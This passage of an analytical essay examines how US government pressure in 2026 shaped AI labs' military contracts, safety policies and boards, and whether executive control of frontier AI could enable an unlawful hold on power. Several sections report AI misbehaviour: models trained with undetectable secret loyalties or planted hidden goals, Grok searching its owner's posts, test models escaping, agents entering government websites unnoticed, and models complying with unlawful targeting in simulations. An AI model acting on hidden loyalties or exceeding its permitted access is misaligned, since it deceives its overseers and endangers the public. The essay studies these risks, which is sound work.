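A better statistical test would compare many similar decisions, such as how long the Commerce Department takes to approve chip licences for companies that donated and companies that didn't. Export law keeps most information about individual licence applications confidential, so only officials or congressional investigators could make that comparison properly.

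## How pressure changes what labs do and how they govern themselves

A lab under government pressure can do what officials ask, change a plan before anyone objects, keep quiet about a policy it dislikes, copy the terms of a competitor that officials favour, or resist. Each response leaves evidence, but that evidence usually also has an explanation that doesn't involve government pressure.

| Response | What outsiders might see | What else could explain it |
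|---|---|---|
| Direct compliance | A request, followed soon by a matching change | The lab had already planned the change |
| Compliance in advance | A change that suits officials, although nobody asked for it | Customers wanted it |
| Silence | Fewer objections, or objections only through trade groups and unnamed sources | The lab has no strong view |
| Imitation | Terms close to those of a lab that officials treat well | Officials offer every lab the same contract |
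| Resistance | A refusal, a lawsuit or a public objection | The lab wants to impress its staff or customers |

Dated internal documents would often settle whether a government request caused a lab to change its policy. If a lab drafted a new policy in May and officials first asked for it in June, the request didn't cause it. Outsiders rarely see such drafts, so they have to rely on published contracts and policies and on comparisons between labs.

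### Military terms after Anthropic's refusal

OpenAI agreed to terms for classified military work on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI said it had stayed out of such work until then because its safeguards weren't ready. Mowshowitz writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that OpenAI had also been happy for Anthropic to take on this burden.

The agreement extracts in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) let the department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", essentially the term Anthropic had refused. OpenAI nevertheless claims three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

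Most of the contract's limits follow existing law. For example, one sentence bars the model from controlling autonomous weapons by itself, but only where a law, a regulation or the department's own policy requires human control. If the department stopped requiring human control, that sentence alone would no longer forbid much. OpenAI responds that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing. The extract cites a dated version of the department's directive on autonomous weapons, but only in a sentence about testing, and the sentence about human control has no date.

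The wording on surveillance became stronger within days. The original text barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. An amendment of 2 March forbids deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with commercially bought personal data, the kind of legal gap that had worried Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. But the amendment covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, so the two sides could still disagree about information on Americans that the model finds while doing something else.

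OpenAI relies on technical controls as well as the contract's wording. Its models run only in the cloud, under classifiers that OpenAI operates and updates, and its security-cleared engineers work with the department. Anthropic had no comparable way to check how the military used Claude. OpenAI can end the contract if the department breaks the terms, but it would then be in a dispute with the customer that excluded Anthropic.

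The department's agreement with OpenAI makes its treatment of Anthropic harder to explain as a purely military judgement. On 27 February, the day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk, the department agreed to let OpenAI control its own safeguards. By the time Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, the department had also accepted the stronger limit on domestic surveillance. Officials could answer that OpenAI had accepted the principle they cared about, which is that the law, not the supplier, sets the limits. Yet OpenAI's classifiers could presumably still block a lawful request, and under the D.C. Circuit's later reading of the 2018 supply-chain law, that ability could expose OpenAI to the same designation.

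Google's terms appear to be looser. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) describes its contract as reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's. According to Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026), the Pentagon may use Google's Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose", and Google reportedly has no veto over how. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google signed the deal on 27 April as an amendment to an existing contract. Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reports that xAI also supplies models for classified use, but little is public about its terms.

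On the day Google signed a classified AI deal with the Pentagon, more than 560 employees published an open letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse such a deal, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. A similar protest in 2018 led Google to give up Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. This time, Google's leaders refused to give in, Fortune (2026) reports.

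One difference between 2018 and 2026 is that refusing had become more dangerous for Google. In 2018 it lost a contract, but by 2026 the government had just tried to cut a competitor off from every military contractor. But Google had already removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance from its AI principles in February 2025, eleven months before Hegseth ordered officials to require terms allowing any lawful use.

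Google can still turn down some military work. Tom's Hardware reports that the company withdrew in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. The review may have had more influence because Google gave up only the chance of a prize by withdrawing.

### Usage policies and safety frameworks

Some changes that look like concessions to the second Trump administration began before it took office, and labs had a commercial reason to seek military customers under either party. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its usage policy in January 2024, when Joe Biden was President.

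Timing is an equally poor guide to why Anthropic changed its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on the policy's history, notes that the original text implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind, but also let it revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them. Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced some numerical thresholds with more qualitative ones. SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, responded by cutting Anthropic's score from 2.2 ("moderate") to 1.9 ("weak"). It cut the score again, to 1.7, a year later.

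In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It published the new version in the same week as Hegseth's ultimatum, but Hegseth was demanding a different change. He wanted Anthropic to give up its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic kept them.

Competition is a better explanation. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI made these changes even though only OpenAI was on good terms with the White House. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* also observes that Anthropic's valuation had risen before each step, so a pause would have cost investors more each time. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's share filing that the company will not slow development unless the rest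 of the industry does too.

Government pressure best explains a policy change when only officials were asking for it. In June, for example, Anthropic promised to show the government its misuse reports before publishing them. Customers had no obvious reason to want this, and competitors had not done it first. Anthropic made the promise while it was trying to get its models back online.

### Who kept speaking

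OpenAI publicly opposed the designation of Anthropic while taking on the Pentagon's classified work. It said it had told the government its position, requested the same contract terms for every lab, and asked officials to try to resolve the dispute. A company on good terms with the administration could therefore criticise one of its decisions, at least just after giving the Pentagon what it wanted.

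Amodei softened his tone but kept his position. On 5 March he apologised for the tone of a leaked message telling staff that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because he had not praised Trump. Anthropic sued four days later. Rugaber and colleagues report that he told reporters at the White House in September, after signing the accord, that the technology "has very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion.

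The 38 AI company employees who supported Anthropic in court took a personal risk that their employers might have preferred to avoid. Trade associations also filed briefs, which let companies object without signing their own names. Some labs were surprised by Trump's talk of government shareholdings but told reporters so only anonymously. Companies that were afraid to speak would likely act this way, but businesses often use trade groups and anonymous briefings even when they have nothing to fear.

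Complete silence is much harder to study, because statements that were never made can't be dated. Researchers could collect the labs' formal comments on proposed federal rules and check whether they became less critical after February 2026. If criticism fell at every lab except Anthropic, which was already in open conflict with the government, that would suggest the others had taken the designation as a warning.

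### Boards and trustees

Company executives negotiated in all the main disputes. Amodei dealt with Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Sam Altman of OpenAI dealt with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It is unclear from public accounts whether either company's board voted on its answer, or whether Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation took part. Amodei sits on Anthropic's board and could easily have consulted the other directors, but no minutes are public.

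OpenAI's formal rules also let the chief executive, or someone he designates, decide first whether a model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The Foundation's safety committee can then halt the release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment and the release plan based on it are adequate. But both the board and the trust must approve the risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other developers already create (Sharma 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). That rule could matter if officials pressed Anthropic to release a model early because China was about to have one like it.

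Safety committees can stop a lab from moving too fast, but they have little reason to resist when the government asks for a delay. If officials ask for two more weeks of tests, a committee that cares about safety will probably welcome them, even if the motive is political. A demand for looser terms on military use may never reach the committee, because a contract for an existing model doesn't involve a release.

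A board can have a legal power and still be unable to use it. OpenAI's directors fired Altman in November 2023, but he was back four days later after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Staff and investors could also help a board resist the government, but investors may prefer a quick settlement to a long dispute over principle.

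Labs can choose directors in response to politics. loops lists Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, among the directors whom Anthropic's trust elected. Someone with that experience can tell a real threat from bluster and knows whom to call, but may also be more willing to compromise. Many large companies recruit former officials for ordinary reasons, so the appointment alone is weak evidence of pressure.

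### What the accord has changed so far

The September accord asked boards to oversee safety but set no dates. On 3 December the White House published some, after its AI task force had met the six companies that signed. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company has promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| A safety monitoring team of its own | 31 December 2026 |
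| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum company standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by a committee of independent directors (a goal only) | 31 January 2027 |

The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Of the existing deadlines, the one for the board committees is the weakest, since the companies need only "aim" to hold the meeting. Anthropic's board already had a safety and risk committee, and OpenAI's Foundation had its own, so these reviews would make the most difference at a company without one.

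A White House task force has helped set the agenda of six company boards. If a committee finds that its company broke the accord, the task force will presumably want to know. Directors who expect officials with power over contracts and licences to read their findings might write more cautious reports, which would make the reviews less useful for safety.

### What Anthropic told investors

In its share-offering document, Anthropic gives the most detailed public account from any lab of what it fears from the government. About 94 of the document's roughly 300 pages describe risks to the business, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic warned that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" regardless of how the lawsuits end, and that customers might delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts.

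In its IPO filing, Anthropic also warned of retaliation, without naming Trump. It wrote that its public positions "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. It said the consequences could include investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. It also mentioned a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the possible return of export controls on its models. Even so, it expects to keep funding political groups and speaking out on AI policy.

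These warnings are weaker evidence than they look. Companies routinely tell investors that policy changes could hurt them, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out, and government contractors do so especially often. Leaving out a risk can expose a company to lawsuits, while including an unlikely one has almost no downside. The specific details are more informative than the general language. A standard warning about regulation would not normally mention employees' visas, and Anthropic's foreign staff had already lost access to two of the company's own models.

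SpaceX's prospectus is only a rough comparison. Gizmodo reports that SpaceX, which owns xAI, warned of a user or advertiser backlash over offensive images from its chatbot, Grok, but apparently not of opposition to AI itself. The omission could reflect better political relations, or just the fact that SpaceX also sells rockets and satellite internet.

### Comparing labs under different pressure

Anthropic faced the harshest public pressure and kept its two military exclusions, while Google faced far less and accepted some of the broadest terms. Taken at face value, this suggests that pressure doesn't work, or even that it makes a lab more resistant.

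But Google was under some pressure too, because it could see what was happening to Anthropic. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show how a lab behaves without pressure. The labs' behavior also partly caused the pressure, since officials punished Anthropic for refusing and would not have given an ultimatum to a lab that was always going to agree.

At the same time, the military wanted more AI, and Tom's Hardware quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, as saying that avoiding dependence on one supplier was a priority. That gave OpenAI and Google a commercial opportunity whether or not they feared political pressure. Accidents in which test models escaped gave the labs another reason to tighten internal controls that year.

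Two comparisons would better test whether fear changed Google's terms. If Google sells the same model to an allied military on narrower terms, its willingness to serve military customers can't fully explain its Pentagon contract. If its drafts from before 27 February contained exclusions that later drafts dropped, the government's treatment of Anthropic would be the most likely reason. Until such documents appear, the influence of fear is plausible but unproven. The evidence of government influence is stronger for Anthropic's concessions and OpenAI's limited release in June, because both followed government demands and matched them.

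### Pressure that made labs more careful

Some of those changes improved safety. Anthropic built a better filter for Fable 5, and OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.6 after government tests. Both companies might have done much of this anyway, but officials gave them a reason to do it quickly.

The December deadlines are a more convincing example. In September, the companies signed a promise that had no dates. A little over two months later, after meeting the task force, they had deadlines for hiring auditors. Officials made the same requests of all six companies and published them, so no company was singled out, but a refusal would have been visible. If the auditors prove independent and have enough access, the pressure will have produced a check that the labs had been slow to create themselves.

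It is too early to tell whether labs have reported incidents sooner since the task force's demand in October. Judging this will require several more incidents and a record of when each lab found the problem and when it told the government. A rise in reports could mean that labs had become more open or that their models were causing more incidents.

### What a board can do when the government is its customer and licensor

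Sharma proposes that a board test its safety promises by asking whether someone has the authority to pause a release, whether the company can afford the pause, and what happens to managers who bypass the rules. Sharma had commercial pressure in mind, but the same questions apply to a demand from the government.

A board can decide in advance which demands the chief executive must bring to it, such as any change to the usage policy or any government say over customers. It can also require a written record of each call. These rules have to work quickly. In June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw two models, and few boards can meet, read the evidence and vote in that time. A small committee that is always available could act that fast, especially if at least one member had a security clearance.

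Sharma suggests modelling a 90-day delay before each launch. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, and it had $131 billion in cash, according to Mowshowitz. At that rate, losing every sale for 90 days would cost it about $16.4 billion, or an eighth of its cash. Anthropic could therefore survive a much worse order than the one in June, though a smaller lab might not last the 90 days. Anthropic's greater weakness is the roughly $800 billion it has committed to spend on computing power, which it can pay for only if customers keep trusting it for years.

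A chief executive who quietly agrees to an official's request may face no penalty, because the agreement looks like good government relations. Directors could treat an unreported concession as seriously as a skipped safety test. However, if the concession was made by a founder who controls the company, the founder can usually replace the directors who object.

Boards might also act together. A day before the accord, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) described a reported plan by the three labs to create their own standards body. The body would be modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. A lab that received an improper request could then point to a common rule instead of defending its own position. But FINRA works under a federal regulator, and a body run by the labs alone could just as easily protect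 its members from the public.

None of these steps makes a lab independent of the government. A board can free the lab from a customer by giving up the revenue, as Anthropic was willing to do with the Pentagon, but it cannot opt out of the government's power to require licences. Even if a lab tried to move abroad, the Commerce Department could claim that taking the model's weights out of the country required a licence.

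## Does executive control of frontier AI endanger democratic government?

A lab's board cannot free it from the government's licensing powers, so a lot depends on what officials do with their influence. The most serious fear is that a President could use AI to stay in power unlawfully. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how a small group might do this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. Applied to the US executive, the argument has four premises:

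1. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people, some of whom refuse unlawful orders.
2. Advanced AI can do the work of many of those people.
3. An executive that steers the labs can get such systems first, or on terms that others lack.
4. Courts, Congress and elections act too slowly to stop it.

If these hold, unchecked executive influence over the labs raises the risk of an unlawful hold on power.

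Political scientists usually define a coup as an illegal attempt by soldiers or other insiders to unseat the sitting executive. A President who ignores an election result is already the executive, so they call his action a self-coup. Elected leaders can also gradually weaken the courts, the legislature and the press. According to research reviewed in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how civilian control could fail, democracies now erode this way more often than through classic coups.

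### Officials and soldiers who refused

In the podcast interview AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson starts with how people stage coups without AI. History strongly supports the first premise. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and told the KGB's Alpha unit to prepare to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had ordered them to drag legislators out. They didn't, and the legislators voted to end martial law less than three hours after he declared it.

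Refusing an order can also fail to stop it. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy refused too, but the third official in line carried out the order. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The army jailed him and sent the troops in under someone else.

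Soldiers who can refuse a tyrant's orders can also overthrow an elected government. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recounts how Chile's military overthrew President Salvador Allende in September 1973, ending 46 years of democratic rule. His coalition had won 44% of the vote in congressional elections six months earlier. A more obedient army would have saved Chilean democracy, so human discretion protects democracy on balance but not in every case.

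*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the premise from soldiers to everyone, arguing that states have served their people only because they needed people to participate, including by working and paying taxes. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to voters, even if no official broke the law.

An unlawful order is easier to carry out when it needs fewer people. Suppose, using invented figures, that an order needs 100 people, any one of whom could stop it by refusing, and each has a 2% chance of doing so. All 100 will comply about 13% of the time. If the order needs only ten people, all of them will comply about 82% of the time. Needing fewer people still helps in practice, although real refusals are messier because one person's refusal encourages others and a determined ruler can find replacements, as Nixon did.

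### What AI can replace in late 2026

*AI Integrity*, a paper from the policy institute IAPS, reports that over 60% of federal employees already use AI daily. But using a model is different from being replaced by one, because an employee who asks a model to draft an unlawful order can still refuse to send it.

Surveillance is probably where AI could replace the most people soonest. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people full-time to watch a population of roughly 16 million. A model that reads messages and combines location records could do much of that work with a small staff, leaving fewer analysts who might object or leak. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst who mostly sides with the government against Anthropic, concedes in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* that many supposed safeguards against surveillance existed only because surveillance took so much effort.

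Physical force is much harder to automate. American policy still keeps a human in the loop for strikes, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, although people delegate more as the systems get faster and more reliable. No public evidence suggests that any government could hold a capital city with machines alone. Davidson and his co-authors argue that it might not need to, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

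An AI system could in principle refuse an unlawful order too, but current models do not do so reliably. According to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026), the evaluator Vals reported in November 2026 that leading models had chosen civilians, ambulances and a real Iranian school as targets in simulated combat. Copies of a model also tend to behave alike, so if one obeys an unlawful order, the others probably will too, whereas soldiers each decide for themselves. Whoever trains the model therefore has enormous influence over whether the order succeeds.

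*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* points out that AI makes a state more capable but also leaves its leaders dependent on the companies that provide it. Engineers and cloud operators could refuse to help, as soldiers once did, but they are far fewer than soldiers and work for companies that officials can pressure. The second premise is therefore partly true now, more so for surveillance than for control by force.

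### Whether competing labs prevent exclusive access

Exclusive access means having much more capable AI than anyone else, including judges, legislators, journalists and the political opposition. An executive with that advantage could find weaknesses in other people's computer systems before their owners could fix them, or plan faster than others could respond.

Competition between labs currently makes it difficult for officials to get exclusive access to better models. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as within a few months of each other. If one lab secretly gave officials a better model, a competitor would probably offer the public something similar soon.

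That lead could grow if AI speeds up AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that when growth keeps accelerating, a small head start becomes proportionally larger, even if everyone is on the same path. If one lab is three months ahead and some measure of capability doubles every six months, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its competitor. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same three months make it eight times as capable. These figures are invented, but Kornbluh reports the evaluator METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI was doing more of the work.

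Competition between labs also offers less protection when one government has power over all of them. In June 2026, officials restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI within two weeks. For a few days, federal agencies were among the organisations allowed to use Mythos 5, while the public had no access to the similar Fable 5. Officials gave security reasons and the advantage was brief, but the same kind of restrictions could give the executive a longer advantage.

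Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to restrict because officials cannot recall the copies. Thompson argues that the best defence against AI will be more AI, and that open models are therefore safer than a few closed ones. Open models would help an opposition party protect its email or check a government claim. But they tend to be less capable than the best closed models, and downloading one does not give the user a data centre, classified records or command of weapons.

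An American President therefore can't easily monopolise frontier AI in 2026. Getting a military version, early access or looser terms is much more realistic, and the third premise requires only that.

### Hidden loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without operators, auditors or users knowing. Such a model might summarise intelligence accurately except where the evidence incriminated the official it served, and staff would keep trusting it because nearly all of its work would be good.

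Researchers have trained open-weight models with secret loyalties that testers could not detect from the models' answers alone. In another experiment, auditors looked for a goal that researchers had planted in a model. Only auditors with the model's weights and training data found it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, and most outside auditors don't get that much access.

A milder form has already appeared in a public product. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically looked up one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description fits xAI's Grok 4, which users caught searching for Elon Musk's posts in July 2025 because the searches were visible to them. Musk was the lab's owner rather than an official.

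Secretly making an AI model loyal to a President would require help from inside a lab, and everyone involved would have to keep quiet. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee (2026) thinks defenders have structural advantages. One is probably that a loyalty that affects a model's behavior in many situations gives testers many chances to notice it, while a very narrow one is less useful to the person it serves.

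The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, points to a conflict of interest. The only agencies in a position to check models for hidden loyalties belong to the executive branch. They have strong reason to look for loyalty to China or a lab's founder, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the President.

AI systems could also be openly loyal to a leader. Davidson and his co-authors warn that a head of state might insist that military AI obey him, presenting this as ordinary command. A contract term that allows any lawful use does not require such obedience, but it protects against an unlawful order only if the executive's own lawyers recognize that the order is unlawful and say so.

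### Slow checks and missing ones

The fourth premise is too strong. Judges can act in days when someone sues, and Judge Rita Lin blocked most of the measures against Anthropic 23 days after the Pentagon's designation. Even a slow check can deter an official who expects to eventually face a judge or voters.

Delay harms a company more than it harms the government. *Questioning Power*, an essay on the Anthropic dispute, describes a scenario in which officials paralyse the lab for three years before it wins in court. By then the lab would have dropped out of the AI race, so winning would do it little good.

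The danger to democratic government depends on whether a late decision can still undo the damage. The June export order lasted 18 days, and Anthropic's models became available again. The damage from unlawful surveillance during an election is much harder to undo, because the winners control the investigation. A slow check is also of little use if the executive can disable it in the meantime by ignoring a ruling or replacing the officials who would enforce it.

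Some checks have become weaker as well as too slow. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut its agency-wide efforts to test major weapons and assess risks to civilians. This work happens before a system is used, so a later lawsuit is a poor substitute for it.

### The case for keeping control with the President

Somebody has to control these systems, and company heads have less right to do so than a President. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of the AI that companies use internally, warns that labs could acquire advanced cyberweapons and intelligence abilities that used to belong to states, without the democratic checks that states have. A lab's leaders could also use that power against an elected government. Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists*, by a professor of political economy, traces the lab founders' worries about constraining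 their own power to emails from 2016 and 2017. In one, OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever objected that a proposed structure could give Elon Musk absolute control of an extremely powerful AI.

Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, thinks companies should accept the elected government's decisions whoever is President. He told an interviewer that a defence company that sets its own limits beyond those in law is asking for a "corporatocracy" (Angelo, 2026, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*).

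Critics reply that an elected official's demand is not a law. Birchtree, a technology blog, argues that Congress had passed no laws on military uses of AI, so the Pentagon was asserting its own power rather than enforcing a decision by legislators. That is a fair reply to the claim that Anthropic defied democracy by refusing a contract term, but it is weaker support for letting Anthropic decide instead, since voters can at least remove a President.

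Elections constrain a President, but less so in a second term, when he cannot run again and voters can punish only his party. They are also the institution most at risk, so knowing that voters can remove a President will not reassure someone who fears he might use AI to escape an election.

National security needs a single chain of command. If a model in a missile-defence system wrongly classifies an order as unlawful, people could die while an officer tries to make it comply. A lab that can make military AI refuse a President's orders could perhaps make it refuse lawful ones. The economist Noah Smith, in an essay republished by Asia Times, goes further and argues that the nation-state must have a monopoly on the use of force.

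Thompson argues more bluntly that if AI becomes as important as nuclear weapons, no government will tolerate "an independent power structure" that claims the right to limit the military. This is mainly a prediction about what powerful states do, so it could be correct even if a particular government was wrong to punish a particular lab.

American soldiers serve under a single chain of command but have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders. A model could follow a similar rule, refusing flagrantly unlawful orders, such as one to fire on a legislature, and leaving doubtful cases to commanders. Amodei argued that autonomous weapons lacked the "critical judgment" of professional troops, which is a better argument for keeping people involved in these decisions than for letting a lab make them.

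A weak executive would also leave the public unprotected from the labs and their customers, because only a government can force a company to withdraw a dangerous product. In November, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and an attack on the power grid. Görgen (2026) reports in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that OpenAI's agents had entered websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in the middle of the year without the company noticing.

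The pseudonymous forecaster nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that AI far more capable than people arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Presidents, prime ministers or dictators play a part in most of these outcomes. In the two likeliest, an autocratic state pulls ahead of democratic ones in AI, or an elected leader joins forces with a top AI company. Company leaders acting alone account for only about 8%, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and stop it.

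These are largely gut estimates, so the exact figures are unreliable. The reasoning behind them is more useful because it supports both sides. Executive power is the main reason a company is unlikely to seize control, so weakening it would increase that danger. But the same power makes an alliance between a President and a lab more dangerous than either alone.

### One national project

Some proposals would end the tension between labs and the government by merging the country's most advanced AI work into a single national project under government direction. Supporters often compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Lawfare contrasts that classified, military-led effort with the Apollo moon programme, and puts the annual cost of each at about 0.4% of American economic output, or $100 billion a year today. Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power,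 enough to fund eight years at that rate, so a project of that size might struggle to keep up with the private labs.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares having one AGI project with having several. AGI means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

| Issue | In favour of one project | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Racing between western labs | Less pressure to skip safety work | Labs lose a reason to examine competitors' models and publish safety research |
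| Racing with China | Pooled computing power could give a lead long enough to allow a pause | China might centralise too, and bureaucracy could slow the project |
| Theft of models | Fewer systems to protect, with more government help | A more valuable target attracts more serious attacks |
| Concentration of power | Rules could limit the project and let companies sell its models | Leaders could drop those rules later |

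Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising AI development would be harmful on balance because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this is very uncertain. Its reasoning about the concentration of power is persuasive. When there are several labs, people outside a secret arrangement have the expertise and motive to expose it. Competition also gives companies a commercial reason to sell their best models widely, whereas a national project would sell them widely only as long as its leaders chose to. And since there is only one President, a single project would get much more presidential attention than any of several labs.

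Nationalisation appeals to people who distrust the labs' owners. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that a technology as dangerous as a weapon of mass destruction cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes, more narrowly, that the government turn the two labs into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially.

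"Democratic control" could mean different things. The Energy Department owns most of the national laboratories, and the President can dismiss the energy secretary. If an AI lab had the same arrangement, nationalisation would take power from the oligarchs but give the executive the control that the third premise warns about. To avoid that, a law would have to give Congress or an independent body real authority over the lab, and the Supreme Court's ruling on presidential firing powers makes such a body's independence harder to guarantee.

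From the opposite direction, Adam Thierer rejects all government control of AI in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He observes that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or public ownership in the name of safety, security or jobs. That pattern is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it doesn't settle whether the government should control AI, since few people think the United States should have left nuclear weapons to private companies.

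Officials might also gain most of the same control without owning a lab, by adding contract terms, customer approvals and shareholdings one at a time. Congress would have to vote on a national project and fund it, but many of these steps would need no vote. An open proposal to nationalise could therefore be easier for the public to judge than influence that builds up gradually.

### Common ground

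Thompson and Amodei disagree over Anthropic, but neither defends current surveillance law as adequate. Thompson dismisses the idea that an unelected executive should set the limits on surveillance, and calls instead for new laws and stronger, accountable oversight. Amodei also says that the law has not caught up with the technology.

Both sides should also want to rule out hidden loyalties in AI systems. A general cannot rely on a targeting system that secretly serves a lab, a foreign government or a politician, and an honest President gains nothing from such a system. Schneier on Security's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) argues against trusting either party to act in the public interest but accepts that the Pentagon may reasonably demand products that meet its needs.

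The main disagreement is about who should decide until Congress acts. People who expect AI to remain an ordinary product can tolerate a mistake by either side, since the government can change supplier and a lab can find other customers. Those who expect AI to rival armies in power think the first mistake could be permanent, but they still have to decide whether they fear an unrestrained President more than an unelected company.

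### Any President and the present one

The four premises apply whoever is President, because they concern powers that pass from one administration to the next. Presidents of both parties have pressed technology companies to do things the law did not require. The Foundation for American Innovation gives the example of Biden administration officials who publicly raised the prospect of antitrust scrutiny because social media platforms cooperated too slowly. A Republican who is comfortable with President Trump approving a lab's customers should consider whether a Democratic successor should be able to do the same.

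Claims about Trump himself need separate evidence, some of which predates frontier AI. In January 2021, after losing the election, he asked Georgia's top election official to "find" enough votes to reverse the state's result, and the official refused. Senior Justice Department officials threatened to resign if he promoted a colleague who supported his fraud claims, and he dropped the plan. Both episodes are also American examples of the refusals in the first premise. Trump has denied wrongdoing, and he left office when his term ended. In 2025 he talked about serving a third term, although the Constitution bars him from being elected to one, and he later acknowledged that he was not allowed to run.

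Some scholars believe that democratic government in the US is already in danger. *Authoritarianism With American Characteristics* (Dalmia, 2026) introduces an August panel on "Authoritarian Consolidation in the U.S." that included the political scientists Francis Fukuyama and Jan-Werner Müller. If these scholars are right about the country, AI would worsen an existing problem. But their view rests on much more than AI policy, and a reader can reject it and still accept the four premises.

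The AI disputes of 2026 are weaker evidence about Trump's intentions. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic a "warning shot". But the dispute did not show anyone trying to use AI to stay in office, and the government obeyed Lin's early order against it.

Kornbluh's complaint about the administration is almost the opposite of Anthropic's. She thinks Trump has let the industry do what it likes, and quotes him as saying in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. The two complaints can both be right, because an administration can be lenient with the industry as a whole and harsh with one company. That combination also does little to prevent an alliance between a President and a favoured lab, which nonplus ranks among the most likely routes to extreme power.

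## Public accountability and the checks that exist now

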